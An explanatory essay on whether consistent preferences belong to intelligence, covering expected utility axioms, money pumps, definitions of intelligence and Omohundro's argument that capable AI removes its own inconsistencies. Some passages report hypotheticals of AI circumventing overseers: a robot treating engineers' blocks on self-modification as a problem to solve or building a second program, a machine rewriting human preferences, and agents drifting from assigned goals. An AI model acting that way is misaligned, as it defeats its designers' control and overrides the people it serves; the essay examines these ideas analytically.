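# Should consistent preferences count as part of intelligence?

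## What are consistent preferences, and what is a money pump?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent's preferences are consistent, or coherent, when they satisfy a short list of rules, the axioms of expected utility theory. The best-known way to break the rules is to have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader who knows about these preferences can offer a series of swaps, each of which the agent wants to make, that leaves the agent with what it started with and less money. Decision theorists call such a series a money pump.

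On some accounts of intelligence, having cyclic preferences makes an agent less intelligent. Whether this is right depends on which of three claims is meant.

The claim may be that consistency is part of what the word "intelligence" means, so an agent with cyclic preferences is by definition less than fully intelligent. No experiment could refute that, so people can only argue over whether the definition is a good one.

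The question may instead be whether intelligence makes agents consistent. Perhaps it does, because a clever agent notices how its contradictions harm it and removes them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used the money pump to argue for roughly this. Or the question may be whether consistency is evidence of intelligence. If it is, learning that an agent is consistent should raise an observer's estimate of its intelligence, much as learning that it has a large vocabulary would.

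One of these claims can be true when another is false. If people who reason well turn out to have more consistent preferences, consistency would be some evidence of intelligence. But schooling might produce both, in which case intelligence would not be the cause of consistency. The causal claim is also hard to combine with the claim about meaning, because "intelligent agents become consistent" is a discovery only if the meaning of "intelligent" does not already include "consistent".

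### Preferences, lotteries and utility

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent prefers A to B when it considers A more desirable, or more worth choosing. It is indifferent when it considers each at least as good as the other.

Economists and philosophers often disagree about what a preference is. Many economists work with revealed preference, which an observer infers from what the agent chooses, whatever the agent reports. Most philosophers think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. The two views differ on whether an agent can lack a preference between two options. An agent that has to choose will pick something, so if preferences are just choices, it always has one. But the agent may have made no judgement about how the options compare, and on the philosophers' view it then has no preference between them.

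Preferences rank outcomes. An outcome can be a state of the world at one moment or a whole history, depending on what the agent cares about. Agents rarely get to choose outcomes directly, so the theory also uses lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability, where the probabilities add up to 1. An outcome that is sure to happen counts as a lottery with only one possible outcome.

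A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. If the agent only has to rank a handful of certain outcomes, any numbers in the right order will do. Ranking lotteries takes more, because the size of the gaps starts to matter. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. How much better is Bangkok than Amsterdam? To find out, offer the traveller a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the gamble is exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. Say this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, and Bangkok must get 3/4, because that is the gamble's expected utility (each prize's utility times its probability, added up):

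1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4

The scale itself is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Utilities of 1, 4 and 5 would describe the same traveller.

An agent is an expected utility maximiser if each outcome can be assigned a fixed number so that the agent always chooses the lottery with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers.

### The four axioms

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit the pattern. There are four conditions.

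- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. A graduate breaks this by having no preference between a career in law and a career in music, and still having none when the law firm adds $100 to its offer.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A coffee drinker breaks this by preferring one lump of sugar to two, two lumps to three, and three lumps to one.
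- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this stays true when the agent mixes each of them with the same chance of some third thing. A gambler breaks this by taking the safer of two bets, then switching to the riskier one when the same slice of winnings disappears from both.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A person breaks this by refusing every gamble that offers $10 and carries any risk of death, however small.

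An agent has a preferential gap between two options when it prefers neither, and still prefers neither after one is slightly improved. The graduate has such a gap between the two careers. It resembles indifference, but an indifferent graduate would prefer whichever career came with an extra $100.

The coffee drinker example comes from *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), a philosopher's book-length defence of the axioms. The drinker cannot taste the difference one lump makes, and prefers less sugar when two cups taste the same. But three lumps do taste sweeter than one, and the drinker likes sweet coffee. Each preference is sensible on its own, but the three together form a cycle.

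Independence is the hardest of the four to grasp. The French economist Maurice Allais published the standard case against it in 1953. Suppose someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets from a hat. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is between a gamble that pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and one that pays $2,500 on 33, and each pays nothing on the other tickets. Many of the same people choose the gamble that pays $2,500.

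No utility function fits both choices. Write u(x) for the utility of x dollars. Taking the certain money means

u(2400) > 0.33 u(2500) + 0.66 u(2400) + 0.01 u(0)

and subtracting 0.66 u(2400) from both sides leaves

0.34 u(2400) > 0.33 u(2500) + 0.01 u(0).

The same kind of subtraction on the second choice gives the reverse inequality. The two choices differ only in the prize on 66 tickets, and within each choice that prize is the same for both options, so under independence it should make no difference. Yet many people who have followed the argument keep their preferences, because they think getting nothing is worse when they could have had $2,400 for certain.

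The other axioms have critics too. People who say they would refuse any risk of death for $10 appear to violate continuity, but they will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, so they may satisfy it after all. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that transitivity can fail because different features may matter in different comparisons, such as speed between one pair of cars, safety between the next, and looks between the last. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than". Even if he is right, it would take a further argument to show that it is also part of the meaning of "intelligent".

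### What the theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks every lottery by its expected utility under some utility function. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The proof generalises the traveller's gamble. By continuity, every outcome between the best and the worst is exactly as good as some gamble between those two, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility. By independence, the agent is indifferent between a lottery and the same lottery with an outcome replaced by its equivalent gamble. Replacing every prize this way and combining the probabilities reduces any lottery to a single gamble between best and worst. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers a higher chance to a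 lower one. Conversely, an agent that ranks by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Its preferences are complete and transitive because any two numbers can be compared and "greater than or equal to" is transitive, while continuity and independence follow from the arithmetic of averages. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out proofs of the utility function's existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step.

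The theorem does not imply that the agent calculates anything, only that its preferences are ordered as if it did. Satisfying the axioms does not take much sophistication either. An agent that is indifferent between everything satisfies all four, with a utility function that gives every outcome the same number.

Researchers now also apply the axioms to AI systems. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests language models against all four. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which studies language models' values, starts with only completeness and transitivity and treats expected utility as a further property. Those two axioms are enough to rank a finite set of outcomes, but they don't determine how strongly one outcome is preferred to another.

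### The basic money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap to something it prefers. It starts with A.

| Swap | Why the agent accepts | Holds afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | A | $0 |
| A for C | It prefers C to A | C | $1 |
| C for B | It prefers B to C | B | $2 |
| B for A | It prefers A to B | A | $3 |

The agent is back where it began and $3 poorer, and nothing in its preferences stops the trader from going round again.

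Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) described the idea in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, ten years before the term "money pump" appeared. In their example, a Mr. S. can choose among three academic jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. When he compares neighbouring ranks, he prefers the more prestigious job because the difference in salary is small. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because that difference is large enough to outweigh prestige. The head of department, who understands this, offers to upgrade him from one job to the next for a small bribe each time. The three philosophers credited Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation with the inspiration.

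Davidson and colleagues objected less to the bribes than to Mr. S.'s lack of a rational choice. In their view, a choice is rational when the agent prefers nothing else on offer, but whichever job Mr. S. takes, there is another he would rather have. That objection would stand even if nobody ever offered him a trade, and Gustafsson doubts that the 1955 story was meant to show a loss at all.

The pump depends on the agent acting on its preferences when it gets an offer, keeping the same preferences throughout, and considering each swap as though no other would follow. Each preference must also be strong enough to be worth the price, though a cent may do if a dollar is too much. An agent with foresight, meaning one that works out its own later choices and takes them into account now, can escape this version by refusing a swap, but Gustafsson constructs other pumps to catch it. Preferential gaps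 are a different problem, because an agent can have gaps without having a cycle to exploit.

### Dominated strategies, and what the theorem leaves out

The agent that pays $3 has followed a dominated strategy, a course of action that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. It could have refused all three swaps and still ended with A, without paying $3.

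A strategy is not dominated just because it involves spending money. Someone who pays $3 for a sandwich gets something in return, and so does someone who enjoys haggling and would happily pay $3 for an afternoon of it. Money is also only a convenient stand-in for whatever the agent values. As Gustafsson points out, an agent that does not care about money does nothing irrational by losing it. A money pump against that agent would have to take something it does want, such as time or comfort.

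The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from a ranking of lotteries and proves that a utility function exists. It doesn't involve money, trades or a sequence of events, and it doesn't show that anyone ends up worse off. *Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces it as the classical "coherence theorem", a common label in writing about AI. That label could easily mislead readers into thinking that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that incoherent agents lose out.

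It takes a separate argument to show that breaking an axiom leads to a loss. In Gustafsson's definition, a money-pump argument for a supposed requirement of rationality shows that an otherwise rational agent who violates it would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. The situation only has to be possible, so a coffee drinker with cyclic preferences may never meet a café owner who exploits them, and may never lose any money. Each axiom also needs its own argument, and some of these arguments assume other axioms. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for independence assumes both completeness and transitivity, and for continuity he finds only something that is "almost a money-pump argument".

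### Other things that go by the name of coherence

Writers also use "coherent" for at least three properties that an agent can have without having consistent preferences.

The oldest of these usages concerns beliefs. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief coherent when no set of bets at the matching odds guarantees a loss, which means they obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. They should think 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and for another that pays $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay $1, whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out a theorem for beliefs, which states that for any betting odds that violate the probability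 axioms, some set of bets guarantees one side a net loss.

Coherent beliefs don't make cyclic preferences consistent. Mr. S. could know the exact probability of everything and still have cyclic preferences over the three jobs. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage connected beliefs and preferences by giving axioms on preferences that imply both a utility function and a set of probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken the probabilities as given.

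Coherence can also mean keeping the same goals over time. Before Ulysses reaches the sirens, he wants above all to get home. He knows that once he hears them he will want to stay, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. His preferences may be perfectly consistent both before and during the song, even though they change. The four axioms apply to the preferences an agent has at one time. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues would have reconsidered their verdict that Mr. S. was irrational if he had changed his mind about two of the jobs partway through.

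For AI systems, the corresponding failure is goal drift, a tendency to move away from the original goal as a task goes on. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), all the agents drifted more in long tasks that required them to adapt while under pressure to abandon the goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer models told to maximise profits in a simulated stock market mostly kept to that goal under such pressure. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too. Neither result shows whether the agents' preferences were consistent at any given moment.

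The most recent usage concerns repeated attempts. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) put the same question to a language model many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the part that stays constant across attempts, such as a tendency to give one particular wrong answer. Variance is the part that comes from the answers differing between attempts. They define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when the model errs the same way every time, to 1, when all of its error comes from variation between attempts. Because it is a share, it can rise while the model improves. If a model's total error falls from 10 units to 4 while its variance stays at 2, its error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

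Measuring error-incoherence requires a right answer, but checking preferences against the axioms does not, because we can see that someone's ranking of drinks is circular without deciding whether tea is better than coffee. An agent can also meet one standard and fail the other. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and reports this on every one of a hundred occasions, is perfectly repeatable but vulnerable to a money pump. An agent that is indifferent between tea and coffee can choose by tossing a coin every morning without breaking any of the axioms.

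## Do the main definitions of intelligence require consistent preferences?

Most of the main definitions of intelligence do not require consistent preferences. Definitions tend to equate intelligence with some kind of success, so whether consistency matters depends on whose goals define success. The agent's own preferences don't matter if a tester sets the goals, but contradictions among them may make success harder if the agent has to achieve what it wants.

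In an IQ test, the tester sets the goal. In Raven's progressive matrices, for example, people look at a short sequence of shapes and pick the image that continues it. Their preferences don't affect which answer is correct, so Mr. S., who has cyclic preferences over academic jobs, could get full marks. The psychologist Keith Stanovich treats rationality as a separate trait that such tests don't measure.

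### Goals set by a tester

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would cover machines as well as people. The two computer scientists collected psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned it into a formula for an agent's score, Υ (upsilon):

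Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent. Formally it is only a policy, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It sends the agent observations and also a reward, a number for how well things are going.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total can never exceed 1.
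- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, roughly the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count for most.
- Σ adds up the weighted rewards over every such environment that a computer could simulate.

No program can calculate K for every environment, so the formula works as a definition but not as a practical test. It is easy to see how it behaves, though, if we pretend that there are only two environments, with complexities of 1 and 2 bits. Their weights are then 0.5 and 0.25. One agent earns 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.8 in the other, and a second agent earns 0.6 in both:

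First agent: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.65

Second agent: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45

The first agent is more intelligent by this measure, and we didn't need to know what either of them wanted.

Legg and Hutter had a practical reason for leaving the agent's own preferences out of their definition. A goal built into the agent would limit it to that one goal, and even a dog or a cat can't be given a new goal in words. So their tester rewards the right behaviour, as an animal trainer does. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, which wins half the time and earns 50 cents a round on average. A player who dislikes winning money and always guesses zero heads would average 25 cents a round. That player would get a lower score even if their preferences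 were perfectly consistent and they were playing well by their own standards.

Cyclic preferences don't automatically lower the score either. Suppose the first agent in the toy example has them, and they lead it to trade in circles in the more complex environment, so that it earns 0.4 there instead of 0.8. Its score falls from 0.65 to 0.55, which is still higher than the second agent's, even if the second agent's preferences are perfectly consistent. If the circular trading instead happens in the simpler environment and reduces its reward there from 0.9 to 0.4, its score falls to 0.40, below the second agent's. If neither environment offers any trades, its score stays at 0.65.

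Some environments even reward an agent for cycling between actions. Legg and Hutter describe one with two actions, up and down, where the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from the previous one. The best policy is to keep alternating. An observer who relied on revealed preference and didn't know about the reward might conclude that the agent prefers up to down and also down to up. Legg and Hutter also describe an environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal there.

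The formula builds consistency into the goals the tester sets. Rewards are numbers, and numbers can't be ranked in a cycle, so no environment can have a goal that ranks A above B, B above C and C above A.

Legg and Hutter consider having the agent supply its own rewards, because the universe doesn't provide them, and the pain of touching something hot arises inside the person who touches it. But an agent in full control of its rewards could give itself the maximum all the time. They think a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the environment and rewards the agent, but for simplicity they treat that system as part of the environment. Even a separate goal system would have to give rewards as numbers, so it couldn't express a cyclic preference.

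*Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (June 2026) also defines intelligence without reference to the agent's preferences. It formulates general intelligence in terms of empirical success across a domain of interaction, taking into account how complex the domain is and how uniform the success. Uniform success means doing about equally well across the domain, which an agent with cyclic preferences might manage. An agent with fully consistent preferences might still fail to achieve it. For example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue always preferred winning, insofar as it had preferences, but it could do nothing except play chess.

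### Goals of the agent's own

Some definitions do refer to what the agent wants. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, whom Legg and Hutter quote, defines intelligence as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life, within one's social and cultural setting. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent machine as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it.

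Taken literally, Omohundro's definition requires consistent preferences. A system that always takes the action most likely to achieve its goal is an expected utility maximiser, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure. But this follows because the definition assumes a single goal that the system either achieves or doesn't, and two outcomes are too few to form a cycle of preferences. Omohundro points out that realistic situations involve conflicting goals, as when a chess robot's owners also want it to play checkers and it has to weigh one game against the other. Three or more such goals could produce a cycle. Omohundro also probably didn't mean to exclude inconsistent systems, because the same talk describes intelligent machines that still have irrationalities to remove.

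The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a looser definition. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He chose this narrow meaning to keep intelligence separate from richer ideas of rationality, and to allow for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

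To show the difference, Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. He would rather face agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but holds that the man could still be very intelligent, because he may be excellent at getting what he wants.

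On any given day, the man's preferences can satisfy all four axioms, with a utility function that gives no weight to future Tuesdays. But when Tuesday comes, he minds the pain like anyone else. On Monday a trader could charge him a dollar to swap a mild pain on Wednesday for agony on Tuesday, then charge him another dollar on Tuesday morning to swap back. If he foresaw the second trade, he might refuse the first. Like Ulysses, he has preferences that change over time, so his case doesn't show that Bostrom's definition allows cyclic preferences held all at once.

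Bostrom writes in parentheses that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain". On this view, intelligence comes in degrees, and an agent can have a great deal of it even if it falls short in some domains.

Bostrom may not have kept to one definition. The online essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that his later book *Superintelligence* uses three: skill at means-ends reasoning, the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can, and a single measurable quantity of general cognitive effectiveness. An agent with cyclic preferences could do well by either of the last two if it was good at the tasks.

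### Does an agent with cyclic preferences have a goal?

If intelligence is skill at getting what one wants, there is a serious argument for including consistency. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may be very good at getting the outcome it prefers from each pair. But it can't combine these skills into a plan, because wherever the plan ends, there is another outcome it would rather have. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who drives in circles without ever improving their situation by their own values. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) makes a related point about a very powerful machine built to satisfy human desires. Because people's preferences are incoherent, the machine couldn't create a world that caters to them, and it might do better to rewrite the preferences.

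A measure from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the argument more precise. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts with the agent's own ranking of possible outcomes. The total number of outcomes is divided by the number that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved. The base-two logarithm of the result is the agent's optimisation power in bits. If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent gets its favourite, the result is 1,024, or 10 bits. If it gets its 16th favourite, the result is 64, or 6 bits. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, so a high score in one domain isn't enough.

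Now suppose there are only three outcomes and the agent's preferences are cyclic, so that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If A happens, two of the three outcomes are at least as good as what the agent got, A itself and C. If B happens, they are B and A, and if C happens, they are C and B. The score is therefore log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits, whichever outcome happens, and the agent's skill or mistakes can't change it.

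The measure needs a ranking to assess ability, and this agent doesn't have one. The agent therefore gets no score, which is different from a low score and isn't a reason to call it unintelligent.

Yudkowsky also warns that an agent with "maximally disordered preferences" could not optimise anything, but the problem there is that the agent cares about too many things, and its preferences could still be consistent. Suppose a switch decides whether the world survives, and setting it to the right position gives off a little waste heat, perhaps a single photon, which nobody cares about. An agent that cared about every photon as much as about the switch would gain nothing by touching it, yet that agent could have a complete and transitive ranking of every possible arrangement of the universe.

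The argument is much weaker against an agent with only a few inconsistent preferences. Suppose an agent ranks the 1,024 outcomes consistently except for a cycle among its top three. Whichever of the three it gets, only that outcome and one other count as at least as good, so it scores log₂(512), or 9 bits, one less than a consistent agent that gets its favourite. If the cycle is lower down, the agent can still get its favourite and score the full 10. Either way, it can do better than a consistent agent that never gets anything better than its 16th favourite. Gustafsson's coffee drinker, whose only contradictory preferences are about lumps of sugar, can still succeed at many other goals.

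Inconsistent preferences about one small matter can still damage a person's other goals. The coffee drinker presumably pays for coffee from the same bank account as everything else, so a café owner who exploited the cycle for long enough could leave the drinker with too little money for other things.

Even if the argument works, it supports only a ban on cycles, not all four axioms. A graduate with a preferential gap between law and music can still succeed, because law with an extra $100 is better than law without it, and either career can leave the graduate with nothing they would rather have. People who make Allais's choices violate independence, but each time they have a favourite and take it. Mr. S., by contrast, is stuck because he prefers another job whichever one he takes. Someone who wants all of expected utility theory in the definition of intelligence will need another argument.

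Another problem is that skill at reaching goals need not be tied to an agent's current goals. Mr. S. can't decide on a job for himself, but he might give superb career advice to a colleague who can. Bostrom says that an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal. Muehlhauser and Helm treat what they call optimisation power as expected performance across a class of goals broader than the rewards in Legg and Hutter's formula, because it includes goals about states of the world. On this reading, we measure an agent's intelligence by how well it would pursue many different aims, and its present preferences are at most one of them. The cyclic agent therefore has an ability that it can't use for itself.

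### Why the best program may be inconsistent

One tradition in artificial intelligence comes close to defining the field by rationality. The standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, organises the field around rational agents, which choose the action they expect to do best on some performance measure. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) describes computer scientist Jon Doyle's proposal to define AI as the computational study of rational behaviour, which in effect equates rational behaviour with intelligence.

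Russell and Subramanian state the ideal exactly. Let f be an agent function, which gives an action for every sequence of observations, and let V(f, E) be the average utility that f achieves over a set of environments E. A perfectly rational agent has the function

f_opt = argmax V(f, E), over all possible functions f,

where "argmax" means whichever f makes V largest. The utility function is external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not contain any representation of it. So the designer's goals set the score here too, but the ideal is so demanding that it does imply consistency. An agent that always maximises the designer's expected utility makes choices that fit the axioms.

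The trouble is that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because it takes time to work out the best action. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end will find the right move, but it may take 10^50 times too long and lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian therefore propose a different standard, bounded optimality. Take a particular machine M and the set L of all programs that can run on it. The bounded-optimal program is

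l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over the programs l in L.

A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must do best. That program may not be the one that would make the best decisions with unlimited time. Suppose one decision rule takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5 on average, while another takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. With a 6-second deadline, the best program uses the 5-second rule.

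Bounded optimality doesn't require consistent preferences, and a quick rule can easily produce a cycle of preferences. For example, a program might compare flats two at a time and have to answer before someone else takes them. Its designer cares about the total of each flat's three scores.

| Flat | Rent | Space | Location | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
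| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Suppose adding up the scores takes too long, but the program can spot the biggest difference between two flats at once, so it chooses by that difference alone. It picks B over A because of the space, C over B because of the location, and A over C because of the rent. These choices form a cycle, much like the one in Temkin's car example. The designer loses nothing, because the three flats are equally good. If their totals differed slightly, the program would sometimes choose a slightly worse flat, which may still be better than missing the deadline. In a market full of traders who charged for each swap, the rule would do badly, and a different program would be best for that machine.

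In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) proves a general result about the conflict between limited computing time and the axioms. The paper considers someone who has to make many decisions at once, such as an investor choosing among hundreds of assets. Camara calls a way of choosing tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the description of the options, which is a generous limit. Even so, if P ≠ NP, no tractable method exactly maximises expected utility for an investor who cares about total income and isn't neutral about risk. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly.

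The investor could instead consider each asset separately. This is quick and satisfies the axioms, but it amounts to maximising a different utility function from the investor's own. Camara proves that, for many objectives, no method that is both tractable and consistent with the axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible payoff, however small. (The proof assumes a somewhat stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.) Other tractable methods do guarantee at least half of that payoff, but they violate the axioms. In what Camara calls a choice trilemma, a method for these objectives can have any two of tractability, consistency and approximate optimality, but not all three.

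This is good evidence against requiring full consistency of any agent with limited time, but it doesn't defend cyclic preferences. Some of the methods Camara describes are greedy algorithms, which build a solution one step at a time and violate continuity, and others choose partly at random. The theorem also concerns worst-case guarantees. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara (2023) answers the objection that worst cases are rare by describing an algorithm that takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. A sensible person would give up after a minute and pick something passable, but their choices would then be optimal only 99% of the time, and the standard definition of rationality requires them to be optimal every time.

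Russell drew a similar lesson for human beings in *Defining Intelligence* (2017). He defines intelligence as the ability to act successfully, but argues that for an agent with limited computing power it makes no sense to ask which single action is rational, and that we should ask how to configure the agent so that it does best on average. Russell reports that many researchers now reinterpret people's apparent irrationality in these terms, as the mistakes one would expect from a program well designed for the brain's hardware. They can show this, in his words, "if you make enough assumptions", but with enough freedom to choose the assumptions, one could excuse almost any mistake.

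Legg and Hutter would keep hardware out of the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward, scores highest on their scale. Its preferences are consistent because it ranks everything by expected reward, but no computer could run it. Russell's standard, by contrast, is the best program for a machine that someone could build, and that program's preferences may well break the axioms.

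## Would an intelligent agent make its own preferences consistent?

An agent with cyclic preferences might not keep them for long. Omohundro argued in two papers that a capable AI system would look for and remove contradictions in its own preferences. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he claimed that self-improving systems converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work on economics. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he described the push towards rationality as one of several "drives", tendencies that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them.

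### Omohundro's argument

The argument applies to any system that pursues a goal, such as a robot built to win at chess. It goes roughly like this:

1. A system with a goal will want to improve itself.
2. Inconsistent preferences waste the system's resources, by its own lights.
3. Markets and evolution remove only the flaws that rivals are exploiting now, but a system that can rewrite itself will look for every flaw that anyone could ever exploit.
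4. A system that removes all of these flaws ends up as a rational economic agent, which is to say an expected utility maximiser.

In support of the first step, Omohundro points out in his talk that a chess robot with a better algorithm will play better in every later game. He doubts that engineers could stop the robot from improving itself. If they blocked its access to its own code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they made it averse to changing itself, it might build a second program to do the work.

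The second step rests on examples like the traveller who drives in circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago. The traveller loses out even without an enemy, because driving in circles uses up fuel.

The third step concerns enemies, who make inconsistent preferences more harmful. A trader who spots the contradictions in someone's bets can take their money, and a species can exploit a rival's irrational behaviour until natural selection removes that behaviour. But a flaw that nobody exploits can survive in a market or an ecosystem indefinitely. Omohundro thinks an AI examining its own design would also consider threats that don't exist yet.

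For the last step, Omohundro relies on the expected utility theorem, which he takes to show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can be exploited. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't show this, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley has found errors in Omohundro's own derivation. But the first three steps could still be right, and they would be enough to predict that capable systems get rid of cycles in their preferences.

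Omohundro predicts that intelligence will cause a system to make its preferences consistent. Evidence could count against this, for example if a very capable system was free to rewrite itself but for years kept contradictory preferences that wasted its resources.

Omohundro claims only that the system has an incentive to eliminate all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, similarly expects a powerful system to approximate the best behaviour "for its level of resources", and to become more rational as it acquires more. This is close to Russell's bounded optimality, under which the best program for a limited machine may choose between flats in a cycle. So the argument predicts that a system will remove the inconsistencies that are worth removing. Which ones those are depends on how much damage they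 do and the resources needed to fix them.

### Pressure from outside the agent

Yudkowsky has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on the agent repairing itself. His 2015 article for the website Arbital, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, describes someone who will pay $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, another $50 to go on to San Jose, and another $50 to return to Berkeley. The passenger has spent $150 to end up in the same place, and even someone who knows no decision theory can see that something has gone wrong. The passenger may notice, or its programmers may if it is an AI, or a training process that rewards good results may make the behaviour less common. Yudkowsky expects any strong and general process of optimisation to eliminate waste this obvious, provided that doing so doesn't take too much computation.

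The article also shows how a version of Allais's choices can lose you money. Suppose you prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. A switch determines which of the second pair of gambles you will play, and it is currently set to the 10% chance. You pay a cent to move it. Someone then rolls the first of two ten-sided dice. Nine times out of ten, you win nothing whichever way the switch is set. Otherwise, you now have a choice between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million, so you pay another cent to move the switch back. You end up one cent poorer in the first case, and two cents poorer in the second, than if you had left the switch alone.

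Yudkowsky claims only that highly optimised agents will *appear* coherent to less capable observers, because perfect coherence would take too much computation. Suppose we ask an AI for the probability that a theorem is true, and then for the probability that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true. If the AI is coherent, the second probability won't be higher than the first. But the lemma may suggest a way to prove the theorem, so the AI may give a higher number the second time. Arbital allows for such mistakes, but we shouldn't be able to predict a large and specific one in advance, since any mistake that is easy for us to find should be easy for the agent to find and fix.

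An intelligent agent can still have inconsistent preferences. Some inconsistencies may do no damage, so removing them isn't worth even a little computing power. A training process may overlook a particular kind of inconsistency. Someone might also build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on an enormous amount of hardware, and then stop it from changing itself or creating successors. That system could be very intelligent and still predictably incoherent. In Yudkowsky's account, then, consistency comes from optimisation, which usually produces intelligence as well.

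Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, distinguishes three ways agents might become more consistent. An agent may reform itself, its designers or a process that selects for success may make it more consistent, or consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones. The agent's own intelligence produces the consistency only in the first case. If designers improve both an agent's intelligence and its consistency, the two will go together without either causing the other. Competition could make the surviving agents more consistent on average even if no individual agent changed.

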